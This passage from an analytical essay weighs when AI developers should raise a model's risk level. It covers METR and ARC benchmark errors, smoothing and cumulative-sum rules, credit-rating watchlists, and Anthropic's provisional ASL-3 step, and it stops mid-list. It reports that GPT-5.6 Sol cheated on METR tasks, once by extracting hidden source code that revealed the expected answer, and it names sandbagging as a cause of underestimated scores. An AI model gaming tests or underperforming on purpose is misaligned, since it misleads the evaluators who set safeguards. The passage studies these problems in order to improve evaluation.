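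Even an accurate score can become too low after release, as people build better tools around the model. ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5, which it tested in July 2026, at 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, later reported 99.95% with the same model and its own harness. Strands ran the test itself and had a product to promote, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the gain, but its direction fits what OpenAI found with Sol. A developer that had rated Opus 5 on its July score alone would have had to reconsider the rating even though no new model had appeared.

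### Errors that make a model look more capable

Leaked test material inflates scores, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. To reduce this risk, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on tasks that the organisers keep wholly or partly private.

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so models could have trained on them. In March, METR (2026) removed these tasks to check whether they had inflated its results. Most 50% time horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR concluded that the likely cause was random error from having so few hard tasks. Almost all of the fall came from a handful of tasks about optimising AI systems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks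 found no sign that the model had memorised them.

METR found other errors that probably do inflate its estimates for the strongest models. A statistical mistake, which it corrected in March, had raised recent results by up to 20%. Errors in the task lengths may matter more. METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and it estimated the rest. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too long, and a model gets too much credit for completing a task whose length is overestimated. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

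Because of how the curve is fitted, better results on short tasks can lower a model's measured time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its measured time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve dropped to 50% at a longer task length.

Cheating can also raise a score. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

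| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | not given |

Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

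Automatic scoring can be too generous even when the model follows the rules. METR's *Notes* also describes a study of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed. Similarly, a model that passes a well-defined hacking test may fail against a real target.

### Saturated tests

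Models now score so close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in ARC Prize's series, that it can no longer measure much improvement. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between June and November 2026, all score 98.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

A saturated benchmark makes a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. On ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, OpenAI's score rose only from 99.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra. With the standard harness, which left room to improve, it rose from 62.7% to 70.3%.

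A saturated test can easily look precise. By the formula above, the interval for a score on 100 questions is about ten points either side at 50%, but less than three at 98%. Scores near the ceiling therefore vary little from test to test or from model to model. A rater who treats steady scores as a sign of steady risk would leave the risk level unchanged while ability kept rising.

Time horizon estimates become less certain near the ceiling, rather than levelling off, because METR extends a curve beyond its longest tasks. When METR excluded Sol's cheating, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper limit of its estimate was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar problem in measuring what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra was close to saturating the tasks,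 and the estimate ranged from eight minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute tested only mathematics and estimated 30 minutes, which is consistent with that wide range.

How much saturation matters for a risk level depends on how hard the test is compared with the dangerous task it represents. If the test is easier than that task, a low score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, provided the testers made a good effort to draw out its full ability. But a perfect score doesn't show whether the model is above the threshold. Repeating the test won't help, so the developer needs a harder one.

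### Which errors justify waiting

Waiting makes the most sense when random error is large and new data will arrive soon. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. On its enlarged task set, the best models' time horizons have doubled about every 89 days since 2024, or grown roughly 12% every two weeks. That growth is small compared with the uncertainty interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction, so a short delay to run more tasks can be worthwhile. If the developer has to wait six months for someone to build longer tasks, the best models' time horizons will have grown about fourfold at the same rate, and newer models may already have overtaken the one being measured.

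A suspiciously high score also justifies a short wait, provided the developer uses the time to look for a specific fault. Testers can remove public tasks, read the model's attempts for signs of cheating, and check the scoring by hand. If they find nothing, there is little reason to wait longer.

Weak elicitation, sandbagging and saturation are reasons to raise a risk level sooner. Repeating the test doesn't correct for any of them, and later improvements in tools will tend to push the model's real ability further above its original score. A developer can allow for this by acting while a score is still some distance below the threshold, but the right distance is hard to know. Changing two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but those games depend heavily on remembering earlier moves, and the same settings might add little on a biology exam. Developers could at least measure the gap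 on the tests they use by running each new model with both a basic and a strong setup, as ARC Prize now does.

When some errors push a measurement up and others push it down, developers may have to rely on other evidence. METR used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. An argument from the trend is least reliable for a model that jumps far ahead of it, which is also when raising the risk rating late would do the most harm.

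## Rules for deciding when a level should change

A developer with a new test result must decide how much weight to give that result against earlier ones, and then how likely danger must be before it raises the level. Simple formulas cover both decisions and show why a rule that suits credit ratings can work badly for AI models.

### Averaging new results with old ones

Exponential smoothing is a common way to stop an estimate from jumping around. After each new result, the rater takes a weighted average:

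new estimate = α × new result + (1 − α) × old estimate.

The weight on the latest result, α, lies between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the rater uses only the latest result. If α is 0.3, seven-tenths of each new estimate comes from the old one, which includes earlier results. Credit-rating agencies do something similar when they move a rating only part of the way toward the level that new information suggests.

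The Epoch Capabilities Index is a convenient scale for showing how smoothing affects a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds the index by combining scores from many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The best score rose by 14 points a year between September 2024 and mid-2026, or 3.5 points a quarter. A hypothetical developer tests its newest model once a quarter, and its models improve at exactly that rate. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

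The error of 3 points is an assumption and is probably too high. Epoch's 90% intervals for the leading models of mid-2026 extend about 3 points either side of the score, which implies a standard deviation closer to 2. The index is also only a stand-in for a test of danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities even if it does poorly on general benchmarks.

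Smoothing makes the estimate trail behind a rising score. Call the steady gap *d* and the rise per quarter *b*. Last quarter's estimate was *d* below last quarter's true value, so it is *b* + *d* below today's. The new result is right on average, and the old estimate has a weight of 1 − α, so the new estimate falls short by (1 − α)(*b* + *d*). In a steady state this must equal *d*, which gives

*d* = *b*(1 − α)/α.

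With α at 0.3, the gap is 3.5 × 0.7/0.3, or about 8.2 points, which is seven months of progress at 14 points a year. With α at 0.8, the gap is about 0.9 points, or a little over three weeks of progress.

In return, smoothing reduces noise. If σ is the standard deviation of one test and *V* is the variance of the estimate, the new result contributes α²σ² to *V* and the old estimate contributes (1 − α)²*V*. Setting *V* equal to the sum of the two gives

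*V* = σ²α/(2 − α).

*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes on quality control, derives the same formula by adding up the weights on all past results. In the example, *V* is about 1.6 when α is 0.3 and 6.0 when α is 0.8.

The mean squared error combines the two problems, since it equals the variance plus the square of the gap.

| Weight on the new result | Gap behind the trend | Mean squared error with the trend | Mean squared error without a trend |
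|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.2 points | 68 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 points | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 (latest result only) | none | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Heavy smoothing is nearly four times as accurate as light smoothing when ability is flat, but ten times worse when ability is rising. In that case, even using the latest result alone is far better than heavy smoothing. The best weight on the latest result in this example is about 0.78, and it would be higher if the test error were smaller.

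Epoch's actual scores show the same gap. Suppose a rater had started with the 136.6 that OpenAI's o1-mini scored in September 2024, then updated the estimate each quarter using the best model released in that quarter. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate at the end of June 2026 would have been 154.5, which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already passed in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had just scored 162.5. With a weight of 0.8, the estimate would have been 161.5.

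Heavy smoothing works well on data that swings around a slowly changing average, which is the kind forecasters often use it for. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, tried several weights on a series of about 100 such observations. A weight of 0.3 gave the smallest typical error, 98, compared with 122 when using only the latest value, and anything from 0.2 to 0.5 did about equally well. The smoothed estimate is too low when the series rises and too high when it falls, so the errors partly cancel out and never grow very large. On a lasting upward trend the estimate is always too low, so a rater that took its weight from a cyclical series would understate the danger of AI models for as long as that danger kept rising.

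### Allowing for the trend

The simplest fix is to add a fixed amount of expected growth to the estimate each period. If the rater knows that ability rises 3.5 points a quarter, adding that amount removes the gap without adding noise. But if the assumed growth is too low, the estimate still trails by (1 − α)/α times the shortfall per period. Epoch found that the best score rose by only 6 points a year before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A rater that kept assuming 6 after the rate had reached 14 would underestimate growth by 2 points a quarter and, with a weight of α = 0.3, would end up 4.7 points behind.

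Another option is to estimate the growth from the data. Holt's method, which Nau also describes, keeps running estimates of both the level of ability and its trend:

level = α × new result + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

trend = β × (level − old level) + (1 − β) × old trend.

β is the weight on the newest evidence about growth. On a perfectly steady trend, the gap in the estimate eventually disappears. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, the noise variance rises only from 1.6 to 1.9, and the mean squared error falls from 68 to 1.9.

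That advantage depends on growth staying constant for years. If growth jumped from 6 to 14 points a year, this version of Holt's method would fall 3.4 points behind after five quarters and still be 2.1 points behind after three years. Raising β to 0.3 would limit the worst gap to 2.7 points and close it sooner, but would raise the noise variance to 2.5. Nau advises against values of β much above 0.1 because the estimates can become very unstable.

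Growth in AI ability is hard to estimate even in hindsight. In another analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 instead of September, with growth of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. Projections are even less certain. Using data available on September 1, 2026, Epoch projected a best score of 169.9 at the end of the year, with a 90% interval from 166.2 to 176.3. That interval is about ten points wide, equivalent to almost nine months of progress.

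A trend estimate is most useful before a model exists, when the developer has no other evidence. Once the developer has tested the model, the new result should usually count for much more than the results of older models. An unusually low score might still justify some reliance on the trend, because weak elicitation could explain it.

### How likely danger should be before the level rises

Even a perfect estimate of probability would leave open what to do about it. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability a level describes. If the developer raises the level, it makes a false raise with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it leaves the level alone, the expected cost is *p* × C_late. Raising the level is cheaper on average when

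*p* > C_false/(C_false + C_late).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle that a program sorting cases into categories should choose the category with the lowest expected loss, even if another is more likely to be correct. By this rule, if raising the level too late is 20 times as bad as raising it unnecessarily, the developer should raise it once the probability of danger passes 1/21, or about 5%.

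Medical researchers also use the formula in reverse, to infer from someone's choices how bad they consider each kind of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, if a developer raises a level only when danger is more likely than not, it is treating late and false raises as equally bad, whether or not it intends to.

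To apply this to a test, the developer has to turn a probability into a score. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points and the developer has no other evidence, a model that scores exactly at the danger threshold has a 50% chance of being above it. A model that scores 5 points lower has about a 5% chance.

| Cost of a late raise compared with a false one | Probability at which to raise the level | Distance below the threshold | Progress this represents |
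|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 points | none |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.5 points | 2 months |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 5.0 points | 4 months |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 7.0 points | 6 months |

The size of the test error affects the bar more than the exact ratio of harms does. People who disagree about whether a late raise is 20 or 100 times as bad would set bars only two points apart, but the bar's distance below the threshold grows in proportion to the error. If the standard deviation were 6 points, a ratio of 20 would put the bar ten points below the threshold. One reason for a wider margin is that large errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, as when OpenAI tripled a model's score by changing two settings.

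The developer should choose the ratio before it sees the results, because anyone who picks it afterwards can justify either raising the level or waiting. For example, a model that scores 4 points below the threshold has about a 9% chance of being above it. With a ratio of 20, the developer should raise the level, but with a ratio of 5 it should wait until the probability reaches 17%. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling capability thresholds while designing a test, because disagreements do far more damage at the final assessment. Its running example is a model that writes code to spread through a computer network and cause damage, with the threshold set at a 10% success rate. A developer could record the probability required to raise the level alongside a threshold like that.

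### Why a late raise can cost so much more

The harm from raising a level too late depends largely on how long the danger lasts after someone discovers the mistake. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model. These steps can prevent most further misuse, though they don't undo earlier harm.

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. People can copy the weights to their own machines and train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can delete its own download page, but it can't recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. If it raises the model's risk level too late, it has no remedy, and the danger lasts until the model becomes obsolete or society builds defences against it.

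Suppose a late raise would leave a hosted model exposed for three months before its developer fixed the problem, while the same model's published weights would remain dangerous for three years. If harm builds up at a steady rate, publishing the weights makes the late raise 12 times as harmful. A ratio of 5 for the hosted model becomes 60, and the probability at which the developer should raise the level falls from 17% to under 2%. The durations are invented, but the example shows why one model may need different thresholds for different kinds of release. A developer could offer the model as a hosted service at one level of confidence in its safety and publish the weights only at a much higher one.

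The case for caution is stronger because published weights can't be recalled, while a developer that wrongly holds weights back can publish them a few months later and lose only that time. Raising a dangerous hosted model's level too late can also be irreversible, because thieves may copy its weights while its security is still weak.

Publishing weights may add little danger if equally capable weights are already public. Withholding weights also does more harm in some ways than restricting a hosted service, because outside researchers can't examine the model directly and companies can't run it on private data. A developer should therefore compare what would happen with and without the release, though it should be careful about using a competitor's mistake to justify its own.

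The harm from a false raise depends on what the higher level requires. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a developer can still go ahead with a model above a capability threshold if it has adequate safety measures. If those measures already exist, the developer pays to run them unnecessarily and they block some legitimate work. If nobody has built them, a false raise can stop a release. A false raise therefore does less harm when the developer has prepared safeguards in advance, so that developer should raise the level at a lower probability that the model warrants it.

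False raises and late raises also harm different people. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses this problem for thresholds that decide which companies need an outside safety audit. Such thresholds can impose undue burdens by catching too many companies or leave dangerous systems with too little scrutiny by catching too few, and groups differ in which mistake they tolerate more readily. For risk levels, the developer bears much of the harm from a false raise through lost sales and extra work, while a late raise mostly hurts outsiders. If a late raise did 20 times as much harm as a false one, but the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the harm from a late raise, the ratio would look like 2 to the developer. It would then wait for a probability of 33% instead of 5% before raising the level.

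### The price of a low bar

A bar low enough to catch danger early also catches some safe models. The share of safe models whose level is wrongly raised depends on how close they are to the bar, and is not the same as the 5% probability of danger at which a developer acts. If the bar is 5 points below the threshold, a model whose true ability is 10 points below the threshold has about a 5% chance of being wrongly raised after one test, and a model 7 points below has a 25% chance.

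If each safe model has a 5% chance of having its risk level raised by mistake, a developer that tests 12 of them has a 46% chance of at least one false raise (1 − 0.95^12). At 25% per model, the chance is 97%. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A fault shared by all 12 tests would produce false raises less often but several at a time.

A low bar for raising a level may still be worthwhile. If each of 12 models has a 5% chance of causing a false raise, there will be 0.6 false raises on average. If a late raise does 20 times as much harm as a false one, those 0.6 false raises do as much expected harm as a 3% chance of one late raise. The low bar is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a late raise across the 12 models by more than three percentage points.

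In this sum, the tenth false raise does as much harm as the first, which seems doubtful if outsiders begin to ignore the warnings and the developer's staff begin to explain away high scores. So it makes sense to look for rules that prevent false raises without causing much delay.

### Hysteresis, second results and cumulative sums

Other fields commonly use three rules for deciding when to change a level. Hysteresis sets separate thresholds for raising and lowering the level. A rater can also wait for a second result before acting. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up moderately worrying results until their total justifies a change.

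The table applies the rules to one invented set of results. The danger threshold is 160, and true ability rises by 3.5 points a quarter, reaching the threshold in quarter 5. The test errors are typical for a standard deviation of 3. To keep the comparison simple, the bar for raising the level equals the danger threshold.

| Quarter | True ability | Test result | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
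| 1 | 146 | 147 | 0 |
| 2 | 149.5 | 152 | 0 |
| 3 | 153 | 151 | 0 |
| 4 | 156.5 | 161 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 160 | 158 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 163.5 | 165 | 4.33 |
| 7 | 167 | 166 | 7.33 |

A developer that acted on each quarter's result would raise the level in quarter 4, lower it in quarter 5, just as the model became dangerous, and raise it again in quarter 6. With hysteresis, it might lower the level only after a result below 154. It would then raise the level in quarter 4, one quarter early, and keep it there. If it instead waited for two successive quarters at 160 or above, it would raise the level in quarter 7, six months late.

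The cumulative sum needs four steps:

1. Choose a score that is clearly safe, here 154, and the smallest rise worth detecting, here 6 points, or two standard deviations.
2. After each test, work out how many standard deviations the result is above the safe score: *y* = (result − 154)/3.
3. Update the sum: new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *y* − *k*), where *k* is half the rise worth detecting, here 1.
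4. Raise the level when the sum reaches a limit *h*, here 2.5.

Results above 157 increase the sum, and results below 157 reduce it, though never below zero. The sum passes 2.5 in quarter 6, so the developer raises the level three months late.

A rule can look better than it is on one set of results, so the next table gives averages for two situations. In the steady one, ability stays slightly less than 5 points below the threshold for 12 tests, so each test has a 5% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. In the rising one, ability increases by 3.5 points a quarter, and one test takes place exactly when ability crosses the threshold. All errors are independent and normally distributed.

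| Rule for raising the level | Chance of a false raise in 12 steady tests | Average delay when ability is rising |
|---|---|---|
| One result at the threshold, with or without hysteresis | 46% | 1 month |
| Average of two tests of the same model | 11% | 1.3 months |
| Two tests of the same model, both at the threshold | 3% | 2.7 months |
| Two successive quarters, both at the threshold | 3% | 4.8 months |
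| Cumulative sum | about 8% | about 3 months |

Hysteresis, or lowering the level only after a result well below the threshold, does not affect the first raise but reduces later reversals. For a model line exactly at the threshold, a developer that followed every result would change the level an average of six times in 12 tests, compared with 1.4 times if it lowered the level only after a result at least 6 points below the threshold. Hysteresis suits a rising trend particularly well, because a raise that comes too early soon becomes correct. In the rising case, the developer has a 13% chance of raising the level before ability reaches the threshold, but nearly always only one quarter early.

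When ability is steady, a developer using hysteresis would take more than eight months on average to reverse a false raise, instead of about three. Hysteresis also makes levels harder to interpret, because two models with the same score can have different levels if one developer's previous model was above the threshold and the other's was not. Löffler noticed a similar problem in credit ratings and suggested, as one remedy, a continuous scale, which has no boundaries to cross and recross. He also lists reasons for keeping grades, including that analysts may find them easier to use and that readers may think a continuous number is more accurate than it is. For AI, a continuous scale would be hard to match to some safeguards, because a developer has to either publish a model's weights or keep them private.

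Waiting for a second result works well if the developer can get one quickly. Testing the same model twice and averaging the scores cuts the chance of a false raise from 46% to 11%, and delays a change in level by only about ten days, plus the time the extra test takes. Requiring both scores to reach the threshold prevents more false raises but is slower, because a dangerous model has two chances to fall short. Waiting for next quarter's model gives no better protection than retesting the current one, takes two months longer on average, and leaves the current model under the lower level until then.

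A second test helps much less if it repeats the errors of the first. If half the variance of the error comes from a fault that both tests share, such as a scoring mistake, the chance that both wrongly reach the threshold rises from 0.25% to about 1.2% per model. Over 12 models, the chance of at least one false raise rises from 3% to 14%. A second test with different questions or software therefore helps more than a repeat of the first.

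Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a cumulative sum adds, at each step, the logarithm of a ratio, which is the new result's probability after the change divided by its probability before. The sum tends to fall while nothing has changed and to climb afterwards. A slightly modified version achieves the shortest possible average delay in the worst case, for any given rate of false alarms. Lowering the limit that triggers the alarm still shortens the delay at the risk of more false alarms. In their example, the average of a series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th reading, which is too little to see by eye. With a limit of 2, the alarm sounds 60 readings after the change. With a limit of 1, it would respond faster but would already have given a false alarm at reading 112.

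These results assume an abrupt change between two known conditions and readings that are independent of each other. But AI ability rises gradually, and a developer doesn't know in advance how a dangerous model will score. The method also works best when changes are small compared with the noise. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares it with a rule that sounds an alarm whenever one reading is three standard deviations from normal.

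| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Average readings until the single-reading rule responds | Average readings until the cumulative sum responds |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a change of one standard deviation, the cumulative sum responds more than four times as fast and also gives fewer false alarms. But ten readings take two and a half years with quarterly testing, and in the worked example the developer's models would have gained 35 points by then. Ability in that example changes by more than one standard deviation between tests, so the latest result contains most of the useful information and adding up old results helps little.

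The method would be more useful for tests that a developer runs every week, such as automated checks on a model during training. Ten readings would then take ten weeks, and the expected change between them would be small. The chapter also describes making the alarm more sensitive at the start by beginning the sum at half its limit instead of zero. The alarm then detects a change of one standard deviation after an average of 6.4 readings instead of 10.4, while false alarms rise only slightly, from one in 465 readings to one in 430. A developer could use this head start for each new training run, when it has the least reason to assume that the old level still applies.

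For a full set of tests on a finished model, the better combination is a bar set by the costs of error, a prompt second test that differs from the first, and hysteresis when lowering the level. With a cost ratio of 20, the bar in the worked example would be 155 instead of 160. Every raise would then come about four months earlier, enough to offset most or all of the average delay from any of these rules. However, the developer would make more false raises among models 5 to 10 points below the threshold, and it could reduce those only by making its tests more precise.

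## Outlooks, watchlists and provisional designations

A developer that suspects a model has crossed a threshold may need weeks of further testing to find out. Meanwhile, it has to decide what to tell the public and which safeguards to use. Credit-rating agencies face a similar problem when they suspect that a company has weakened but aren't sure enough to downgrade it, and in the 1980s they introduced two signals for this situation. An outlook is a published statement of which way a rating is likely to move over the next year or two. A watchlist is a published list of ratings that the agency is actively reviewing and expects to decide within months.

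Since 2025, AI developers have used provisional designations, treating a model as if it had reached a higher level before anyone has established that it has.

### How outlooks and reviews begin and end

An agency changes a company's outlook when it notices a change in risk but doesn't yet know whether the change will last. If it comes to think the rating itself may need to change, it puts the company on the watchlist. Hamilton (2006), in *The Information Value of Credit Rating Outlooks*, compares this to separating a signal from noise, with each step marking greater confidence.

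A specific event, such as a merger or an unexpected fall in profits, often prompts a review. In *The price impact of rating announcements*, Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge (2005) read a random sample of 30 reviews for downgrade and found that 60% referred to a recent announcement by the company. They also read 30 downgrades, and only 10% mentioned anything new. The rest relied on long-running trends or information already public.

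According to *Understanding Moody's Corporate Bond Ratings and Rating Process* (Moody's, 2002), a Moody's outlook looks about 18 months ahead, and a review typically takes up to 90 days. Hamilton found that reviews lasted about 90 days on average. Negative outlooks lasted about a year, though individual cases varied widely. An outlook can continue until the agency changes it, changes the rating or opens a review, but a review has to end with a decision to change or confirm the rating. One committee opens the review, and a separate committee makes that decision, usually after meeting the company's managers.

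The insurance broker Aon went through both stages. S&P gave it a negative outlook in August 2003, after an earnings report showed profit margins below its competitors'. In October 2004 regulators announced an investigation into Aon's business practices, and S&P downgraded the company and put it on review for another downgrade. Aon settled with the regulators in March 2005. S&P then closed the review without changing the rating, but Fitch downgraded the company after considering the same settlement.

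### What the signals predict

Hamilton followed 7,431 companies and other bond issuers that Moody's rated between 1995 and 2005. The table shows what happened within a year to issuers with each signal. Ba is the safest letter grade below investment grade on Moody's scale, and B is the next safest.

| Signal | Rating lower after a year | Rating unchanged | Rating higher | Ba companies that defaulted | B companies that defaulted |
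|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On review for downgrade | 65.9% | 31.2% | 2.9% | 4.06% | 18.11% |
| Negative outlook | 24.5% | 70.9% | 4.6% | 0.91% | 8.89% |
| Stable outlook | 10.6% | 81.6% | 7.8% | 0.71% | 3.82% |

Companies with the same rating could therefore have very different risks. A B-rated company on review for downgrade was almost five times as likely to default within a year as a B-rated company with a stable outlook. Ba-rated companies on review defaulted slightly more often than B-rated companies with a stable outlook, even though their published rating was a full letter better.

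Pooling all the grades is misleading because it makes a negative outlook look riskier than a review. Across the whole sample, 6.32% of companies with a negative outlook defaulted within a year, compared with 5.45% of those on review. The outlook figure is higher because Moody's often leaves its weakest companies on a negative outlook without ever reviewing them. Their credit quality can change so fast that they may default or need a downgrade before a review could finish. Moody's often skips the waiting period for the companies whose credit quality changes fastest, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to use a long one for AI models.

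The signals also made the ratings more accurate. Hamilton adjusted each company's rating in the direction of its signal, by two notches if it was on review and by one notch if it had a positive or negative outlook. Over five years, this raised the accuracy ratio from 66.2% to 71.1%. It also nearly removed the drift in ratings. Once Hamilton accounted for a company's current outlook, a recent downgrade by Moody's added almost no information.

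*Confidence sets for continuous time rating*, a study of how companies move between ratings, modelled companies with the same rating as being in either a normal or an "excited" state, each with a different chance of moving again. Its data did not include outlooks, but it suggested that a negative outlook would be a natural marker of the excited state. It also cited a 2004 study by Hamilton and Cantor, which found that outlooks strongly affected the chance of a rating change.

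A review does not guarantee a downgrade. In Hamilton's data, 60.9% of reviews for downgrade ended in one. The 65.9% in the table is higher because it counts downgrades at any time in the following year, including some after a review had closed. Moody's had earlier put the share of reviews that ended in the expected change at between 66% and 76%. Some rating changes also come without warning. Of 341 rating changes that Moody's made during part of 2004, 60% followed a review and 14% an outlook in the right direction, according to Investment Executive's *Global default rate unchanged in September, Moody's says* (2004). The remaining quarter or so followed neither.

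### Which announcements move prices

If a signal contains news, prices should move when the agency publishes it. Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge tested this with credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default and cost more when the borrower looks riskier. They matched daily prices to 2,014 announcements about 439 borrowers by Moody's, S&P and Fitch between 2001 and early 2005. They removed announcements that fell within days of another one, since both might reflect the same event, and adjusted for wider market movements.

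Reviews for downgrade had the largest effect, raising the price of insurance by 0.9% around the day of the announcement. Downgrades and changes to a negative outlook each raised it by about 0.2%. These figures exclude announcements that followed another within 60 working days. The effect of downgrades was also less certain, because it was not significant in one of the three statistical tests.

Part of the effect comes from rules rather than information. A review raised the price by 1.3% for companies rated BBB, which a downgrade can push below investment grade, but by only 0.5% for A-rated companies. Investors may have been preparing for a forced sale as well as learning something new about the borrower. In the final version of the same paper, Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge (2006) also found larger effects for small companies and for those the agencies rated differently. Fewer analysts follow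 small companies, so investors have fewer other sources to check. Outsiders know even less about an unreleased AI model, so a developer's early warning is especially informative.

Hamilton converted swap prices into equivalent ratings and found that a company's implied rating fell by about one notch around a review. Slightly less than half of the fall came in the 90 days before the announcement, and the rest came in the ten days starting with the announcement. A review is more timely than a downgrade, but investors have often noticed the problem before the review begins.

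### The watchlist as a bargain

A review also gives the company time to fix the problem. Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, in *Credit ratings as coordination mechanisms* (2006), developed a theory in which this is the watchlist's main purpose. In their theory, lenders' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If lenders expect a company to take big risks, they charge it more interest. Safe projects may then earn too little to cover the interest, so the company takes the risks. If lenders expect it to be careful, they charge less, which makes safe projects worth choosing.

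Either outcome is stable once lenders expect it, and a credit rating gives them a common expectation. When something threatens that expectation, the agency puts the company on watch and in effect offers its managers a deal. The agency confirms the rating if they do enough to repair the company's position, and downgrades the company otherwise. The paper calls this an implicit contract because nobody signs anything.

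Bannier and Hirsch (2010), in *The economic function of credit rating agencies*, tested the idea on Moody's ratings from 1982 to 2004, which include several years before Moody's had a watchlist. They found that Moody's used the watchlist mainly to give investors better information when the borrower was strong. For weak borrowers, it seemed to work as Boot and colleagues had proposed, by pushing companies on watch to avoid steps that would make them riskier. A companion paper using the same data, *The economics of rating watchlists*, found that Moody's rating actions became more informative overall after it introduced the watchlist.

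How far the bargain applies to AI depends on what a level measures. OpenAI assigns its High level without considering safeguards, so the company can't lower the result by improving them during a review. It can only find out whether the model has the ability, or retrain the model. Anthropic considers safeguards in its judgement, so it can legitimately avoid a higher level by improving them.

The bargain also needs a rater that is separate from the company it rates. Moody's can threaten a company with a downgrade, but an AI developer rates its own models, so no outsider is offering it that bargain. A regulator or outside evaluator with the power to set levels could offer it.

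### Better warning, or an excuse for delay?

In its 2002 consultation, Moody's considered dropping or simplifying outlooks and changing more ratings without a formal review. Investors and companies opposed both ideas. Moody's concluded that it would keep the signals and might "tolerate some delays" to make sure it had considered the relevant information. But if a company planned to sell bonds before a review would normally finish, Moody's might speed up its decision and use the best information it had.

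There is a strong case for the signals as a source of information. Suppose an agency has concerns about 100 companies. On Hamilton's figures, about 61 will need a downgrade at the end of a review and 39 will not. If the agency downgraded all 100 immediately, it might have to reverse dozens of the downgrades. If it puts them on watch instead, it warns investors just as early and avoids most of the reversals.

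But this protects only people who act on the signal. Fund rules and loan contracts that depend on the rating alone aren't triggered until it changes. Micu and colleagues found that downgrades that followed a review came an average of 32 working days later. For anyone bound by such a rule, the watchlist doesn't shorten that delay. It may lengthen it, since an agency that has already published a warning can expect less criticism if it then acts slowly.

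A developer's safeguards depend on the model's risk level, so an AI watchlist that added no safeguards would leave a possibly dangerous model under its old controls while the developer investigated. The watchlist would also come very late. Moody's can keep investigating when the chance of a downgrade is about 60%, but a developer that thinks raising the level late is 20 times as bad as raising it unnecessarily should already have acted when the chance that a raise was needed reached about 5%.

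### Provisional levels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had not used for any earlier model. It applied them as a precaution and called the step provisional, because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could clearly rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. On the same day, it released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, under a lower tier.

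Anthropic could do this without holding the model back for long because it had started preparing months earlier. The public log of its scaling policy, which Anthropic (2023) began with the first version, includes a plan for ASL-3 from October 2024. The plan had four layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who could use the model with which safeguards
- classifiers, or AI filters, that checked requests and answers in real time
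- slower monitoring that examined conversations in more depth
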